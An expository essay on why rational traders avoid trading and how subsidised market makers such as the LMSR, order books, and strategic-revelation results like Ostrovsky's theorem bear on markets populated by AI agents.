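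Their main theorem is that every two-player game with finitely many moves has such an equilibrium if and only if the two levels always differ from some point on. A difference of one is enough. If the levels are identical, some games have no such equilibrium.

Their example is Matching Pennies, where each player shows heads or tails. Ann scores a point if the coins match, and Ben scores if they differ. Suppose Ann is at level 2 and repeats the pattern heads, tails, while Ben is at level 3 and repeats the pattern heads, tails, tails.

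| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | H | T | H | T | H | T |
| Ben | H | T | T | H | T | T |
| Winner | Ann | Ann | Ben | Ben | Ben | Ann |

Over six rounds, each move in Ann's block is paired with each move in Ben's block exactly once, so she can't time her moves to fit his. Her best strategy is to play tails every time, which wins two-thirds of the rounds instead of half, a gain of 1/6. With longer blocks, Ben can mix heads and tails more evenly, and her gain shrinks towards zero.

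If both have the same level, their blocks line up, and one of them, say Ann, wins at most half the rounds. She could instead choose a block that matches Ben's fixed sequence move for move and win every round, so she can gain at least 1/2.

Li and Deng also consider players who may use shorter blocks than their maximum. Matching Pennies then has no equilibrium at any pair of levels. Suppose Ann's block is at least as long as Ben's. If she wins less than two-thirds of the rounds, she can cut her block to his length and win them all. If she wins two-thirds or more, Ben can reverse every move and raise his share from at most one-third to at least two-thirds. Either way, one of them can gain at least 1/3 by changing strategy.

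Li and Deng's theorem doesn't support their conclusion that slightly unequal AI agents could stop trade in a market and perfectly matched ones could produce a lot of it. They call the absence of an equilibrium "trade", on the grounds that players who can always do better will keep adjusting. But players who keep changing their strategies have not exchanged anything, and in the model the players never do so, because each commits to a whole sequence at the start. Real markets can also have heavy trading in equilibrium, as when gamblers or hedgers take part. The model has no contracts, prices or private information, so neither player has to decide whether to accept an offer from someone who may know more.

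The instability also depends on players being unable to choose at random. In ordinary Matching Pennies, if both players toss a coin to choose, neither gains by doing anything else. Language models usually use random numbers to choose their words, so two identical copies can be unpredictable to each other. At most, the theorem suggests that predictable agents of equal power may have no stable way to play outguessing games. It doesn't address what Ben should infer when Ann offers him a contract.

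### Same facts, different conclusions

Computing power can matter more directly when traders have the same data but analyze it differently. Suppose Ann and Ben both have the full data from the drug's trial. Ann reruns the statistics, finds a mistake, and puts the chance of approval at 30%. Ben reads the company's summary instead and puts it at 70%.

Ordinary probability theory can't describe uncertainty about what follows from facts one already knows. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from arithmetic, and a statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it. A perfect Bayesian would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. The no-trade theorems likewise assume traders who have already drawn every conclusion that follows from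 what they know.

Ann and Ben won't necessarily trade, because Ben can treat the result of Ann's calculation like a report he hasn't read. If he knows that she checks the statistics before she offers to sell, her offer is evidence of what she found, and he should decline. Differences in computation lead to trade when an agent misjudges what the other has worked out, for example if Ben assumes that Ann, like him, has only read the summary.

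Aaronson describes a related result of Hanson's about "Bayesian wannabes", agents who know what an ideal reasoner would do but lack the computing power to do it. Under certain assumptions, if two of them knowingly disagree about the world, they must also disagree about something that doesn't depend on the state of the world, which in principle more computation could settle. Only some reasoning errors are enough to cause speculation. Geanakoplos works out which ones in *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus*, using conditions such as "nondelusion", meaning that an agent never rules out the true state.

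A market can also combine what different traders have worked out. Garrabrant and colleagues proved this for a reasoner that posts a price for every sentence in a formal language. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, and a slow process publishes proven theorems day by day. The traders are programs that see the prices and place orders. The time each may spend computing per day grows at most polynomially with the number of days. The prices satisfy the "logical induction criterion" if no such program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

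A program that counts the ones in sentences such as "1 + 1 is even" and "1 + 1 + 1 is even" can buy the true sentences long before the slow process proves them. It would profit without limit unless prices came to match its results. Another program might notice that a sentence and its double negation have different prices, buy the cheaper one and sell the other. If no program can predict distant digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" settles near 10 cents. Every program has access to the same axioms and published theorems, so the price combines the results of their computations, not private information.

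Garrabrant and colleagues also show how to find such prices. If a trader's orders change smoothly as prices move, there are prices at which it would not trade. They combine a growing list of traders into one "supertrader" and post the prices at which it would not trade. As in Milgrom and Stokey's equilibrium, the price can reflect the information without any trade, but here there is a procedure for reaching it. The procedure works because the algorithm, unlike an ordinary exchange, has each trader's complete strategy and can calculate what the trader would do at any price.

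Some sentences may never be proved or refuted, so a trader could run up debts on contracts that never settle. To prevent this, the algorithm accepts a trade only if the trader could afford it in every case that the theorems proved so far don't rule out, as *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains.

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". It uses computing power inefficiently, its guarantees apply only in the long run, and it has no way of choosing which questions are worth thinking about. Its traders buy from and sell to the reasoner, which has to honour its posted prices and can lose a limited amount to each trader, so they never have to find someone to take the other side of a bet.

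## How a subsidised market maker gets rational agents to trade

Hanson's market maker works on the same principle as the reasoner in *Logical Induction* but is simple enough for everyday use. It grew out of an older method of paying a single forecaster for an honest probability.

### Paying one forecaster

Suppose a sponsor wants to know how likely Ann thinks the drug is to be approved, and offers to pay her $100 times the probability she gives to the outcome that occurs. Ann thinks approval is 80% likely. If she reports 80%, she expects 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20 = $68. If she reports 100%, she expects $80, so she exaggerates.

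A proper scoring rule is a payment for a probability forecast that is highest in expectation when the forecaster reports her true belief. Under the logarithmic rule, the sponsor pays

a + b ln r,

where r is the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred, b sets the stakes, and a is a constant large enough to make her take part. With b = 100, Ann expects a − 50.0 if she reports 80%, a − 52.6 if she reports 70% and a − 54.5 if she reports 90%. If she reports 100% and the regulator rejects the drug, her loss has no limit.

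The argument assumes that Ann cares only about her average payment. A forecaster who dislikes risk will usually report a less extreme probability than she believes. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) studies rules that stay proper for an agent with a given aversion to risk.

A scoring rule needs no counterparty, so the no-trade theorems don't affect it. But a sponsor who asks several people has to combine their answers. Suppose Ann and Ben both start at 50% and, after reading a report, both say 80%. The combined estimate should be 80% if they read the same report, and 94% if they read two independent ones. The sponsor can't tell which from their probabilities alone. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, described scoring rules as working with one forecaster but giving no good way to combine many. Ordinary markets combine many opinions,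 but they fail when only one person knows anything, and rational people have no reason to join them.

### From a scoring rule to a market

Hanson's solution lets traders share one scoring rule in sequence. The sponsor posts an opening forecast, and anyone may replace the current forecast at any time. Once the outcome is known, each trader receives the score of her forecast minus the score of the one she replaced.

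Ann can't change the forecast she replaced, so she still does best by reporting what she believes. She gets zero if she leaves the forecast alone, and she expects a profit from changing it whenever she disagrees with it. This holds for a trader who trades once, but one who can come back later may gain by misleading the others first.

The sponsor pays each forecast's score to the trader who made it and collects the same score from the trader who replaced it. These payments cancel, except at the two ends:

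traders' total profit = score of the last forecast − score of the first.

A thousand traders therefore cost the sponsor no more than one trader who ends at the same forecast.

Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, showed that such a scheme is equivalent to a market maker that sells ordinary contracts. The logarithmic version, the LMSR, is the best known. Chen and Pennock (2010), in *Designing Markets for Prediction*, called it the de facto standard and listed Microsoft and Yahoo! among its users. Suppose there are n possible outcomes, and the market maker has sold qᵢ contracts that pay $1 if outcome i occurs. It keeps track of a cost function,

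C = b ln(e^(q₁/b) + … + e^(qₙ/b)),

and a trader pays the amount by which her purchase raises C. The price of a contract on outcome i is

pᵢ = e^(qᵢ/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + … + e^(qₙ/b)).

The prices always add up to $1. Taking logarithms of the second formula gives b ln pᵢ = qᵢ − C. A trader who moves the price of outcome i from p to p′ pays the change in C and receives the change in qᵢ if outcome i occurs. Her profit is then b ln(p′/p), which is the difference in logarithmic scores.

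The same formula limits the sponsor's loss. The final price can't exceed $1, so if all n outcomes start at 1/n, the traders together can win at most

b ln n.

For a yes/no question with b = 100, the sponsor can lose at most $69.31 if the price opens at 50%. A sponsor who thinks an event is unlikely should set the opening price to match their estimate of its probability. If the price opens at 4%, the loss could reach $322, but the average loss is at most about $17 if 4% is a fair estimate.

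The logarithmic rule also lets a market maker cover combinations of questions without increasing its maximum loss. Ten separate yes/no markets with b = 100 can lose at most $693 in total. A single market covering all 1,024 combinations of the ten answers can lose at most 100 ln 1,024, which is also $693. Hanson proved that, with three or more outcomes, only the logarithmic rule lets someone bet on a drug's approval *given* that a rival drug fails without changing the price of the rival's failure. The remaining obstacle is that, in the worst case, updating prices across many linked questions is computationally intractable.

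### Ann and Ben with a sponsor

In the case where Ann and Ben could not agree on a price, the prior is 50%. Ann has a favourable report that is right 80% of the time, and Ben has an unfavourable one that is right 70% of the time. A sponsor now opens an LMSR at 50 cents with b = 100.

Ann buys about 139 "Yes" contracts for $91.63, which moves the price to 0.80. Ben infers her report from the price, combines it with his own, and sells about 85 contracts, which lowers the price to 0.63.

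| | Ann | Ben | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit if the drug is approved | $47.00 | −$23.64 | −$23.36 |
| Profit if it is rejected | −$91.63 | $61.09 | $30.54 |
| Expected profit when trading | $19.27 | $7.58 | |

Ann and Ben both expect to gain when they trade. Once Ben has revealed his bad news, Ann's position is worth about −$4, but her decision was still sound because, given her report, there was a 62% chance that his would agree with it and make her position worth about $34. Averaged over all the reports they might have received, Ann expects to gain $19.27 and Ben $5.32, and the sponsor expects to lose the total, $24.59.

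Ann and Ben still share a prior, both are rational and know it, and neither is hedging. The subsidy removes Tirole's assumption that the traders' gains sum to zero or less. If the market maker counts as a trader, Milgrom and Stokey's condition that every party finds the trade at least as good as staying out also fails, because the sponsor expects to lose but has committed to the terms in advance. Chen and Pennock describe the result as a positive-sum game that even rational, risk-neutral traders should play.

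Even with the subsidy, neither Ann nor Ben wants to trade again at 63 cents until one of them learns something new.

### How large the subsidy has to be

The parameter b determines how much the sponsor can lose and how far each trade moves the price. Buying ten "Yes" contracts at an opening price of 50 cents raises the price to 52.5 cents if b is 100 and to 73 cents if b is 10. Chen and Pennock say that choosing b is "more art than science". They describe a variant by Othman and colleagues in which b grows with the number of contracts sold. Prices in this variant add up to slightly more than $1, and the excess works like a fee that funds the increase in b.

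A more principled way to choose b is to consider how much traders earn for information. *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information*, a LessWrong post, shows that a trader's expected profit from learning something is b times its mutual information with the outcome, which is how much it reduces uncertainty on average. The post calls b the price of one bit, but with the natural logarithms used here, one bit, enough to settle a 50–50 question, is worth 0.69b. Ann's report reduces uncertainty by 0.193 units, so with b = 100 it is worth $19.27.

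An agent should therefore pay for a report only if it costs less than this. The cost may be a data subscription or, for an AI agent, the computing needed to read a thousand pages of trial documents. Suppose each report costs $5:

- Ann buys hers if b is at least 26.
- Ben trades after her, and his report adds only 0.053 units to what the price already reflects, so he buys only if b is at least 94.
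- With b = 94 the sponsor can lose $65 and loses $23 on average, for two reports that cost $10 to produce.
- If Ben trades first, b = 61 is enough for both, and the average loss falls to $15.

Each additional report usually adds less information, so the subsidy must be large enough for the last useful trader to cover its costs, which means earlier traders earn more than their costs.

Cheap agents make much smaller subsidies workable. A sponsor who will risk only $10 on a yes/no question can set b at about 14.4. Ann's report is then worth $2.78 and Ben's 77 cents. Few human analysts would work for that, but an agent that can read a report for a few cents would. This supports Buterin's hope for tiny markets, as long as agents can find the information cheaply. A subsidy of that size won't pay for a laboratory experiment, for example.

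The choice of scoring rule matters as well as the stakes. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) looks for the rule that gives the strongest incentive to gather information when the sponsor's payments are capped. The logarithmic rule is best in some settings and the quadratic rule in others, depending on what the forecaster can learn.

A sponsor may have to pay for more than the market maker. In *The Market Is the Reward*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) simulated markets on whether datasets would come out on time, with a sponsor who divides a fixed budget between liquidity, a monitor who looks for evidence, and checks on how contracts settle. Making liquidity ideal raised their measure of the market's performance by 0.37 if the sponsor did it first, and by nothing if it came last. Better information added only 0.09 when it came first, before traders could act on it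 at a reasonable price, and 0.33 when it came last.

When the sponsor paid the monitor per report, the monitor filed the same findings repeatedly, and wrongly settled contracts rose from 0.80 to 2.22 per simulated world. An LMSR avoids this problem among its traders, because an agent earns nothing by repeating information the price already reflects. The simulated worlds were stylised, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to real markets.

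### Traders who buy information as they go

A subsidy does not always start trade. In Tirole's example, a contract pays only if two coin tosses differ, and each of two traders sees one toss. Neither toss alone changes the odds, so an LMSR that opens at 50 cents stays there and the sponsor's money goes unclaimed.

Economists call a contract separable if this can't happen, whatever the prior. In *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition*, Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024) asked whether letting traders buy extra signals during trading solves the problem. In one of their examples, two traders both value a contract at 4/7 of a dollar, or about 57 cents, when it is actually worthless. The first buys a noisy signal and lowers his estimate to 36 cents. The second had already narrowed the possibilities to two, and in the one where the contract has value, the first trader's estimate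 would have stayed at 57 cents. She concludes that the contract is worthless, moves the price to zero and profits without buying a signal herself.

They prove that if signals are cheap enough, this works for any contract that pays a different amount in every possible state, however the initial information is divided among the traders. A slight drop in the cost of signals can be enough to stop the market getting stuck at an uninformative price. Cheaper information doesn't always make the price converge sooner, though.

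The result is weaker for ordinary event contracts. If a contract pays $1 in at least two states and nothing in at least two others, there is some division of information under which the market can get stuck at any positive signal cost, provided signals never rule out a state with certainty. Most yes/no contracts are like this. For example, a drug can win or fail to win approval in more than one way.

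The coin example shows why. Suppose Ann and Ben start out 99.9% sure that the tosses differ, and seeing one toss doesn't change that. Another clue would be worth less than it costs, so neither buys one, and the price stays at 99.9 cents. A price stuck in this way is rarely wrong, but the error can be large. Here, the price would be almost a dollar too high if the tosses matched.

### Money tied up until settlement

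Hanson's design requires every trader to deposit the most she could lose. Ann can lose $91.63, so the market maker holds that much of her money until the verdict.

If the verdict is a year away and a safe bond pays 4%, she stops buying at about 77 cents. A larger b doesn't help, because her expected profit and her deposit grow in the same proportion. The sponsor has to pay interest on deposits or accept a price below her estimate.

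Deposits are a serious problem for Buterin's dispute markets, which pay traders in only about one case in ten thousand. At a price of 50 cents, Ann expects to make 30 cents per contract if her case is drawn, so her average return across all cases is 0.006% of her deposit. The bond, at 4% a year, earns 0.011% in a day, so she does better with the bond unless the sponsor draws the cases within about half a day, whatever the value of b. Hanson's paper discusses letting traders use earlier bets as collateral for later ones. Something similar would help here, since an agent that trades in thousands of disputes will rarely have to pay out on more than one or two.

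### Who pays for a public price

Whitaker and Mazlish doubted that anyone would provide the subsidies they thought necessary. Anyone can read a public price, so most of the people who benefit from it don't pay for it. They also thought that a subsidy was an expensive way to buy a forecast, since it has to reward a whole crowd instead of paying one consultant. Finally, institutions usually want reasons and conditional forecasts as well as a single probability, and analysts already supply those.

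The second objection only partly applies to an LMSR. The sponsor's maximum loss doesn't depend on the size of the crowd. But the sponsor has to raise b for a larger crowd to cover its costs, as the example with Ben's $5 report showed. Cheap agents weaken this objection more than the market design does. Conditional forecasts are also less of a problem than Whitaker and Mazlish suggested, because an LMSR can price combinations of events. The market still doesn't reveal the reasons behind a price unless the agents have to publish them.

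Cheap agents do not remove the free-rider problem. *Prediction markets and the need for “dumb money”*, a blog post, defends subsidies because fast and accurate forecasts are a public good, and governments and foundations already pay for many public goods. It adds that a market contributes little where free poll averages already forecast well enough. A company that runs a market among its own agents can keep the price to itself, so it has no free riders.

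### Subsidising an order book instead

Kalshi and Polymarket use order books instead of the LMSR. An order book is a list of standing offers to buy and sell, posted by traders. Polymarket began with an automated market maker and later switched (Aldridge 2026, *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*). In *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) give several reasons why exchanges prefer order books: an LMSR needs money up front for every market, its operator can't adjust it after launch, and American derivatives rules assume an order book.

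Aldridge concludes that an automated market maker is worth its cost when counterparties are scarce, and that an order book does better once enough traders arrive. In a market of capable agents with no gamblers or hedgers, counterparties stay scarce however many agents join, because none of them wants to take the other side of a trade.

A sponsor can subsidise an order book by paying a dealer to keep offers open. The dealer has a clear advantage over the LMSR because he can withdraw his offers as soon as news breaks. If the regulator announces the approval while the price is 63 cents, the LMSR still offers shares at that price, and the first agent to react collects up to $46 for news that everyone is about to hear. The LessWrong post suggests lowering b after important facts become public, so that the sponsor doesn't pay for free information.

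The LMSR is better at rewarding only accuracy. Gu and colleagues study a strategy they call proper betting, in which a trader buys as many contracts as it would take to move a market maker based on a chosen scoring rule to her own forecast. For any market, they prove that

expected profit = score gap + divergence − liquidity loss.

The score gap is how much better the trader's forecast scores than the market price. The divergence measures how far apart the forecast and the price are, and it is never negative. The liquidity loss is the extra she pays because her own buying raises the price.

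In an LMSR, the last two terms cancel. Ann pays $91.63 for her 139 contracts and expects to make $19.27, which is the score gap. If a dealer offered unlimited contracts at 50 cents, she would pay $69.31 for the same 139 and expect to make $41.59. The extra $22.31 in expected profit is the divergence.

A trader can therefore profit from a deep order book just by disagreeing with it, even if her forecasts are worse. Gu and colleagues tested this on 94,453 forecasts that 18 AI models had made on past events. One version of GPT-5.5 lost 15.4% of the money it bet because it was less accurate than the market, but gained 32.2% from disagreeing with the market's prices, for a return of 16.8%. The simulation assumed that bets don't move the price, which favours the trader. In a 26-day live trial on Kalshi, an agent using proper betting turned $200 into $361. Without its three best and three worst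 trades, the return was 24%. One of the researchers works for Kalshi.

A sponsor who pays for deep quotes in an order book may therefore reward bold forecasts as well as accurate ones. The theorem also takes the quotes as given, but someone has to supply them.

AI forecasters might act as dealers. A dealer offers to buy slightly below its estimate of a contract's value and sell slightly above it, and earns the gap, called the spread. *Calibrated Agents as Market Makers* derives how wide the spread must be for a forecasting agent to profit. The worse the agent's estimates, the wider the spread it needs, so such agents may be most useful in neglected markets where spreads are already wide. In simulations, average profit fell from $5.83 to $1.72 as the agent's calibration got worse.

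The paper also tested five leading language models on 15 settled Polymarket questions. Their estimates were within about 3 percentage points of the market price on average, but their true error was as high as 44 points. Fifteen questions are too few to measure that gap precisely, but a dealer who checks his estimates only against market prices could badly misjudge his risk. The paper's model leaves out competition between dealers and the risk of holding a large position.

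A dealer who must break even also needs some customers who are no better informed than he is. Suppose he opens at 50 cents and his only customer is Ann. She buys only when her report is favourable, so the contracts he sells her are worth 80 cents on average. He breaks even only if he charges 80 cents, and at that price she has no reason to buy.

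## Whether rational traders reveal what they know

In the subsidised market, Ann and Ben each traded once, and each did best by moving the price to what they believed. Most markets let traders trade more than once. A myopic trader maximises the profit on her current trade, so she still moves the price to what she believes. A strategic trader maximises profit over all her trades, and she may earn more by waiting or by bluffing, which means trading against her own information to mislead the others. The sponsor could then pay the full subsidy for a price that stays wrong until shortly before the market closes.

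### The last trade and the ones before it

A trader on her last turn has no reason to mislead anyone. She can't change the profit on her earlier trades and has no later trades to prepare for, so under the scoring rule she earns the most, on average, by moving the price to her true belief. Chen and Waggoner (2017) prove in *Informational Substitutes* that each trader's final trade is truthful in every equilibrium, meaning every set of strategies in which no trader can gain by changing only her own.

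Suppose the order of trading is Ann, Ben, Ann. Ben has only one turn, so he trades truthfully. Ann can work out his report from his trade, and she then moves the price to the value that the two reports together support. The price therefore starts and ends in the same places whatever Ann does on her first turn, so the market maker pays the two of them the same total on average. Ann does best by opening with the trade that minimizes Ben's average profit.

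How much the trader keeps depends on what his report is worth at that point. In an LMSR, a report earns b times its mutual information with the outcome. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2022) proves that this amount must be calculated given everything that earlier trades have revealed.

### When waiting costs money

Ann again has the 80% report and Ben the 70% report. With b = 100 and an opening price of 50 cents, Ann has three obvious opening moves. The table gives the average profits, to the nearest ten cents, if Ben takes her first trade at face value.

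| Ann's first turn | Ann's total profit | Ben's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Trades on her report | $19.30 | $5.30 |
| Leaves the price alone | $16.40 | $8.20 |
| Bluffs, trading as if her report said the opposite | $7.50 | $17.10 |

If Ann waits, Ben profits from the information they share. Bluffing is worse for her than waiting. To bluff when her report is favourable, she has to sell a contract she values at 80 cents until its price falls to 20 cents, which costs her $63.90 on average. She recovers $71.40 on her second turn, but Ben also profits from the distorted price, because he uses his own report to correct his estimate.

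Ann's and Ben's reports are substitutes, meaning each is worth less to someone who already has the other. Chen and Waggoner give the example of a barometer reading and a look at the sky for someone deciding whether to take an umbrella. In the extreme case, two traders have seen the same decisive document, so the first to trade collects the whole reward and the other gets nothing.

Signals are substitutes under the logarithmic rule if they are independent once the outcome is fixed. *Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a market on whether a product was made from good or poor materials. Each trader has bought one unit and knows only whether it broke in its first month, which happens to one unit in a hundred if the materials are good and one in ten if they are poor. The paper proves that when signals are independent in this way, immediate truthful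 trading is the only equilibrium of the LMSR. Chen and Waggoner extend the result to other scoring rules, using a stricter definition of substitutes that also covers traders who reveal only part of what they know. They also prove that if signals don't meet this definition, there is some order of trading for which no equilibrium has everyone revealing what they know immediately.

### When waiting pays

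Suppose Ann and Ben each toss a coin in private, and a contract pays $1 if the two coins land differently. Each coin comes up heads 60% of the time, so the contract is worth 48 cents at the start. If Ann sees heads, she values it at 40 cents, and if she sees tails, at 60. Either coin alone gives little information about the payout, but both together determine it.

With b = 100, the first person to reveal a coin earns $1.93 on average, and the second earns $67.30. Suppose the order is again Ann, Ben, Ann. Ann leaves the price alone on her first turn. Ben has only one turn, so he trades, which reveals his coin to Ann and earns him $1.93 on average. She then moves the price close to either zero or a dollar.

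If Ben trusted Ann's trades, she could do even better. Suppose she sees heads but buys up to 60 cents, as if she had seen tails. The bluff costs her $6.82 on average. Ben combines the false tails with his own coin, becomes certain of the wrong answer and bets everything he has on it, with Ann taking the other side. Since Ben can foresee this, he can't assume that an early trade shows what Ann saw.

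These coins are complements, because each is worth more to someone who already knows the other. Temperature and dew point are complements for predicting rain, which is likely when the two are close. Chen and Waggoner prove that when signals are complements in their strict sense, traders delay revealing them as long as they can in every equilibrium where strategies remain sensible after unexpected moves.

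Independent signals that jointly produce the outcome are complements under the logarithmic rule. Chen and colleagues give the example of an election in which each voter knows only their own vote. They show that truthful trading is not an equilibrium in such cases, and that if trading can go on forever, no equilibrium reveals all the traders' information within a finite number of trades.

Their remedy is to shrink the profit or loss on each successive trade by a constant factor. The price then approaches the fully informed value exponentially, at a rate that depends on the factor and on how complementary the signals are. This limits delay but doesn't eliminate it. With the two weighted coins, Ann still prefers waiting to revealing her coin at once unless the payments fall by about 83% from one trade to the next. Shrinking the payments also weakens the incentive to report news that traders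 only learn late.

Real information is often a mixture of substitutes and complements. Kong and Schoenebeck describe cases where a trader does best to reveal part of a single bit immediately and the rest at the end. Chen and Waggoner also found that in most cases a designer can't turn a given set of signals into substitutes by choosing a different scoring rule.

Wellman, Hong and Page (2012), in *The Structure of Signals*, contrast noisy measurements of an outcome with predictions that people make from different parts of the facts, such as one person judging a used car by its age and another by its mileage. Measurements are often independent once the outcome is fixed, but predictions from partial facts almost never are, at least when each is a yes or no. Fifty AI agents that each read one chapter of a drug's trial documents are closer to the people judging the car, so a sponsor can't count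 on them to trade at once, even though their signals may not be complements.

### Agreement that reveals nothing

If the two coins are fair, this is Tirole's example again, and delay turns into a standstill. There are four equally likely results, and the contract pays in two of them:

| | Ben: heads | Ben: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: heads | $0 | $1 |
| Ann: tails | $1 | $0 |

Every row and every column contains one winning result, so seeing one coin leaves a trader's estimate at 50 cents. Ben learns nothing from Ann's inaction, because she would have done the same with the other result, and the price stays at 50 cents however many turns they take. Together they know the answer, for which the sponsor would have paid $69.31 with b = 100.

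Kong and Schoenebeck call this a false consensus. From outside, it looks like a well-informed market on an event that really is a toss-up. They prove that it can't happen when signals are independent given the outcome, because such signals are substitutes, which are worth no more together than the sum of their separate values. Suppose 50 traders have nearly agreed, and each could earn at most 10 cents from their remaining private information. If their signals are substitutes, the market is missing at most $5 worth of information. Complements have no such limit. In the example above, two pieces of information worth nothing separately are worth $69.31 together.

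Nearly fair coins are almost as bad as exactly fair ones. If each coin lands heads 51% of the time, the first trader to reveal a coin earns about 2 cents on average and moves the price by about a cent, so a small fee is enough to keep both traders out.

### Ostrovsky's theorem

Traders with complements may delay trading, and with some contracts they may never start. Ostrovsky (2012) shows in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders* that if the contract is separable, the price eventually reaches the right value even when traders delay.

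For a given division of information, a contract is non-separable if, under some prior, every trader values it at the same price v whatever they have learned, even though v is wrong in at least one state that the prior allows. Otherwise it is separable. The fair-coin contract is non-separable, with v equal to 50 cents.

Ostrovsky's theorem covers two kinds of market. In the first, which uses a market scoring rule, traders take turns without limit before the close. The second is based on economist Albert Kyle's 1985 model, in which informed traders and noise traders submit orders at the same time, and competing market makers see only the total and set the price at the contract's expected value given that total. Ostrovsky's version holds auctions halfway through the trading period, then three-quarters of the way through, then seven-eighths and so on, with less noise trading each time. In both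 markets, if the contract is separable, the price converges in every equilibrium to the value that the traders' pooled information supports. If the contract is non-separable, the price fails to converge to that value for some prior and some equilibrium.

The argument is easiest to follow for the scoring rule, using a hypothetical observer who shares the prior, knows everyone's strategy and sees every price, but has no report of her own. Her estimates can't drift in a predictable direction, because she would already have allowed for the drift. Because they are also bounded, they must converge.

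Suppose prices settle while the observer still thinks the contract might have either of two values. Because the contract is separable, some trader, with some possible report, values it differently from the current price. That trader could make a profit of at least some fixed size with one trade, however late. But as prices settle, the profit the trader can expect from sticking to their strategy shrinks towards zero, so at some point they would gain by abandoning it, which means the strategy was not part of an equilibrium. The observer must therefore end up certain of the value, and if the price still differed from it, even the observer could profit by correcting the price.

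Ostrovsky also gives a test for separability, which builds on work by Peter DeMarzo and Costis Skiadas. For a given price v, the test assigns a number to each possible report of each trader, like a vote on whether the contract is worth more than v. The contract is separable if and only if, for every v, the numbers can be chosen so that the votes sum to more than zero in every state where the contract is worth more than v, and to less than zero in every state where it is worth less.

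For the fair coins at v = 0.50, the votes for "Ann heads" and "Ben tails" must add up to more than zero, and so must those for "Ann tails" and "Ben heads", so the sum of all four votes must be positive. But the votes for two heads must add up to less than zero, and so must those for two tails, so the same sum must be negative. No choice of numbers can meet all these conditions.

Suppose a contract pays $1 if a product ships on time, which requires two components. Ann knows whether one is ready and Ben knows whether the other is, and each component has an even chance of being ready. A vote of +1 for "ready" and −2 for "not ready" passes the test at any price between zero and a dollar. The reports are still complements. With b = 100, the first trader to reveal a report earns $21.58 on average and the second earns $34.66, so each would rather go second. Ostrovsky's theorem implies that the price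 will still come to reflect what both traders know.

Contracts that pay in exactly one state of the world, like this one, are always separable. So are contracts whose value is the sum of the traders' signals or increases with that sum. An ordinary event contract usually pays in many states, so whether it is separable depends on what each trader knows.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem covers only the price near the close. Before then the price may be far from the right value, and the theorem gives no rate of convergence. It also assumes that traders are risk-neutral, share a prior and draw the correct inference from every trade, given everyone's strategy. Ostrovsky mentions that other economists have extended the result to risk-averse traders, under a stronger condition than separability. Only experiments can show whether language models can do the required reasoning, and Galanis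 has run one with separable contracts.

Traders also have to be able to keep trading. In Kyle's model with a single informed trader and a fixed number of auctions, the final price gets arbitrarily close to the right value as that number is increased. With several informed traders, Ostrovsky needs an extra condition because he can't rule out that some of them might cooperate to keep the price wrong. For example, two fully informed traders might both take moderate profits from a wrong price, each knowing that if one broke the arrangement, the other would correct the price at once. He leaves open whether such equilibria exist. Learning algorithms might also arrive at such arrangements.

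Even with a non-separable contract, the price in a scoring-rule market converges to the right value in every equilibrium in which traders don't randomise, unless the prior is one of a few exceptions, such as exactly fair coins. Ostrovsky doesn't know whether this holds when traders do randomise, or in Kyle's model. The example of nearly fair coins suggests that this result would help little in practice, because a profit of 2 cents has to be enough to start the process.

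### Choosing the contracts

A designer can avoid the standstill by offering different contracts. *Designing Informative Securities* (Chen, Ruberry and Wortman Vaughan, 2012) gives the example of a market on whether a candidate will win the US presidency. A caucus-goer in Iowa knows whether the candidate will win that state's early vote, but not how that will affect the election. An analyst in Washington knows whether the Iowa result will decide the candidate's chances, but not who will win there. As in the two-coin problem, the price stays at 50 cents.

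The solution is a second contract that pays if the candidate wins Iowa. The caucus-goer trades it, and the analyst infers the Iowa result from its price and moves the price of the main contract to zero or a dollar. The sponsor may not care about Iowa, but the traders need a way to express what they know about it.

Offering a contract on every possible state of the world always works, whatever the traders know, but the number of contracts quickly becomes unmanageable. For example, the 50 US states can vote in more than 2^50 combinations. Needing the probability of only one event doesn't reduce the number much. If the event occurs in 500 of 1,000 possible states, a designer who doesn't know how the information is divided among traders needs at least 499 independent contracts to be sure of learning its probability.

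A designer who does know how the information is divided needs only one contract. For the two fair coins, the contract could pay $1 if Ann's coin is heads plus $2 if Ben's is heads. Its price opens at $1.50. Ann moves the price to $2 if she sees heads and to $1 if she sees tails, and Ben then moves it to $0, $1, $2 or $3. Each final price corresponds to one pair of results, so anyone can tell from it how both coins landed. The general version assigns every possible signal its own power of ten and pays the sum of the powers for the signals traders actually receive.

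Such a contract would puzzle human traders, so the paper also considers a designer who must choose from a list of natural contracts. Finding the smallest set of these that works is NP-hard, meaning no known method does it quickly in every case. A company that runs a market among its own agents has an advantage because it knows which agent read which document, and its agents can handle an odd contract.

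### Traders who fear the worst

All of this assumes that each trader has a single probability for the event. For an unfamiliar event, a trader might only be able to put the chance between 60% and 80%. An ambiguity-averse trader judges each trade by the probability in that range that makes it look worst.

Such a trader leaves the price alone if it is already within her range, say 60% to 80%. At 65 cents, buying loses money on average if the chance is 60%, and selling loses money on average if it is 80%. If the price is 50 cents, she buys only until it reaches 60. Her trades therefore depend on the price when she arrives.

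*Information Aggregation Under Ambiguity* (Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis, 2024) shows that Ostrovsky's result can fail under ambiguity. Its example is a contract that pays $1 if Britain votes to leave the European Union. Either Leave wins, Remain wins, or the government cancels the referendum. One trader knows whether the government has cancelled it, and the other knows whether Remain has won. The contract pays in exactly one of these states, so it is separable.

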